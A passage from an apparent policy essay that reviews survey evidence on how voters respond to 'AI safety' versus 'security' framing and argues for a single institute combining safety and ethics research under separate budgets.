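The "safety" proposal was more popular than the "security" one, even among Republicans, and the "security" proposal divided the parties, but the two differed in more than that word. The "safety" proposal makes testing mandatory. The "security" question, whose wording the AI Policy Institute (2026) published separately, describes how the federal government has been working with companies to let its experts test models. Some Democrats may have been reacting to Trump's government rather than to the word "security".

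The nine-point gap between the parties may also be due to chance. The margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about 7 for the roughly 339 Republicans. If the sample had a similar number of Democrats, a gap this large could easily appear even if the parties did not really differ.

The survey also asked voters to choose between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI opportunity, which is close to the contrast Vance drew in Paris. Voters preferred safety review by 69% to 19%, which suggests that the word "safety" does not put most of them off.

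Gallup also found that 80% of American adults would keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if they slowed development, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The question combined safety and security, so the result doesn't show which term people preferred. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats.

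The preference also appears outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States judged policies with varying features. In all seven countries, they generally put safety ahead of innovation. The experiment did not test what people want to call such policies.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey that did ask about safety and bias separately. In March 2024, 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans rated from 1 to 7 how important various features were when they chose an AI service. Americans gave an average of 5.65 to measures against dangerous or illegal content and 5.54 to efforts to reduce bias, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Germans gave 5.29 and 4.75. Supporters of the Democrats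 and the German Greens rated both features higher than other respondents did.

Most surprisingly, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people who supported free speech more strongly were slightly more likely to value safety measures and bias reduction, the opposite of what one would expect from the censorship argument. They suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's output as human speech. Their survey was about products rather than government programmes, and it predates Trump's return to office, so opinions may since have hardened along party lines.

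In research on campaign messages, priorities make more difference than labels. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people, which suggests that a security programme would please some of the voters who distrust AI ethics.

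This seems to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's finding that 84% of voters consider losing control of AI a serious risk that Congress should address. But agreeing with a survey statement takes almost no effort, and the format encourages people to agree, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

Events may change the ranking. Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberals and conservatives used dials to react to messages about AI. The first version of the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version told the story of the Hugging Face incident instead. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), people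 then stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as fearmongering. The firm gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script, so this is weak evidence that the story caused the shift.

Engagious also found conservatives more willing to accept specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents, than "more regulation" in general. So a minister who wants support from both parties can probably gain more by saying exactly what a public programme will test than by giving it a better name.

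### Joint safety and ethics programmes

Putting safety and ethics researchers in one programme would let each group catch mistakes that the other tends to miss. Suppose a company tightens its model's filter after a test shows that the model gives dangerous advice about viruses. A safety researcher checks that the dangerous answers have stopped. An ethics researcher might ask whether the filter now blocks harmless medical questions from people who write in non-standard English. If it does, the company can fix both faults before release, whereas two separate programmes might find them a year apart.

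Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's practical suggestions include joint doctoral programmes, red teams drawn from both fields and shared standards for peer review. Safety researchers could also share their better tools for examining what happens inside a model.

The fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms is a weak objection to joint work, at least as far as public opinion goes. Hoes and Gilardi saw one hint of this effect, in the second of their three experiments. Among its 3,000 participants, headlines about existential risk lowered ratings of the damage immediate harms would do by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear among the 4,800 participants in the third experiment.

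Money is a better reason for caution because, unlike public concern, a budget is fixed. If one committee has to choose between funding a pathogen test and a hiring audit, its members' views on extinction will decide the choice, and the field with more seats will tend to win. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that nobody has a settled procedure for cases where the two fields recommend incompatible measures.

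Supporters of work on catastrophic risk might also worry that a joint programme would expose it to attacks on "woke" research. They have only limited reason to, since the British and American institutes kept their tests for weapons and cyber attacks in 2025 even though they lost the work on bias that had been in the same programme.

The better design is therefore a single institute with separate budgets for catastrophic risks and discrimination. A legislature could give the institute a duty to work on each and to publish the results separately. The same staff could test a model for both, using the same access to the company's systems. A government could still stop either kind of work, but it would have to ask the legislature for the change instead of dropping a few words from a list.
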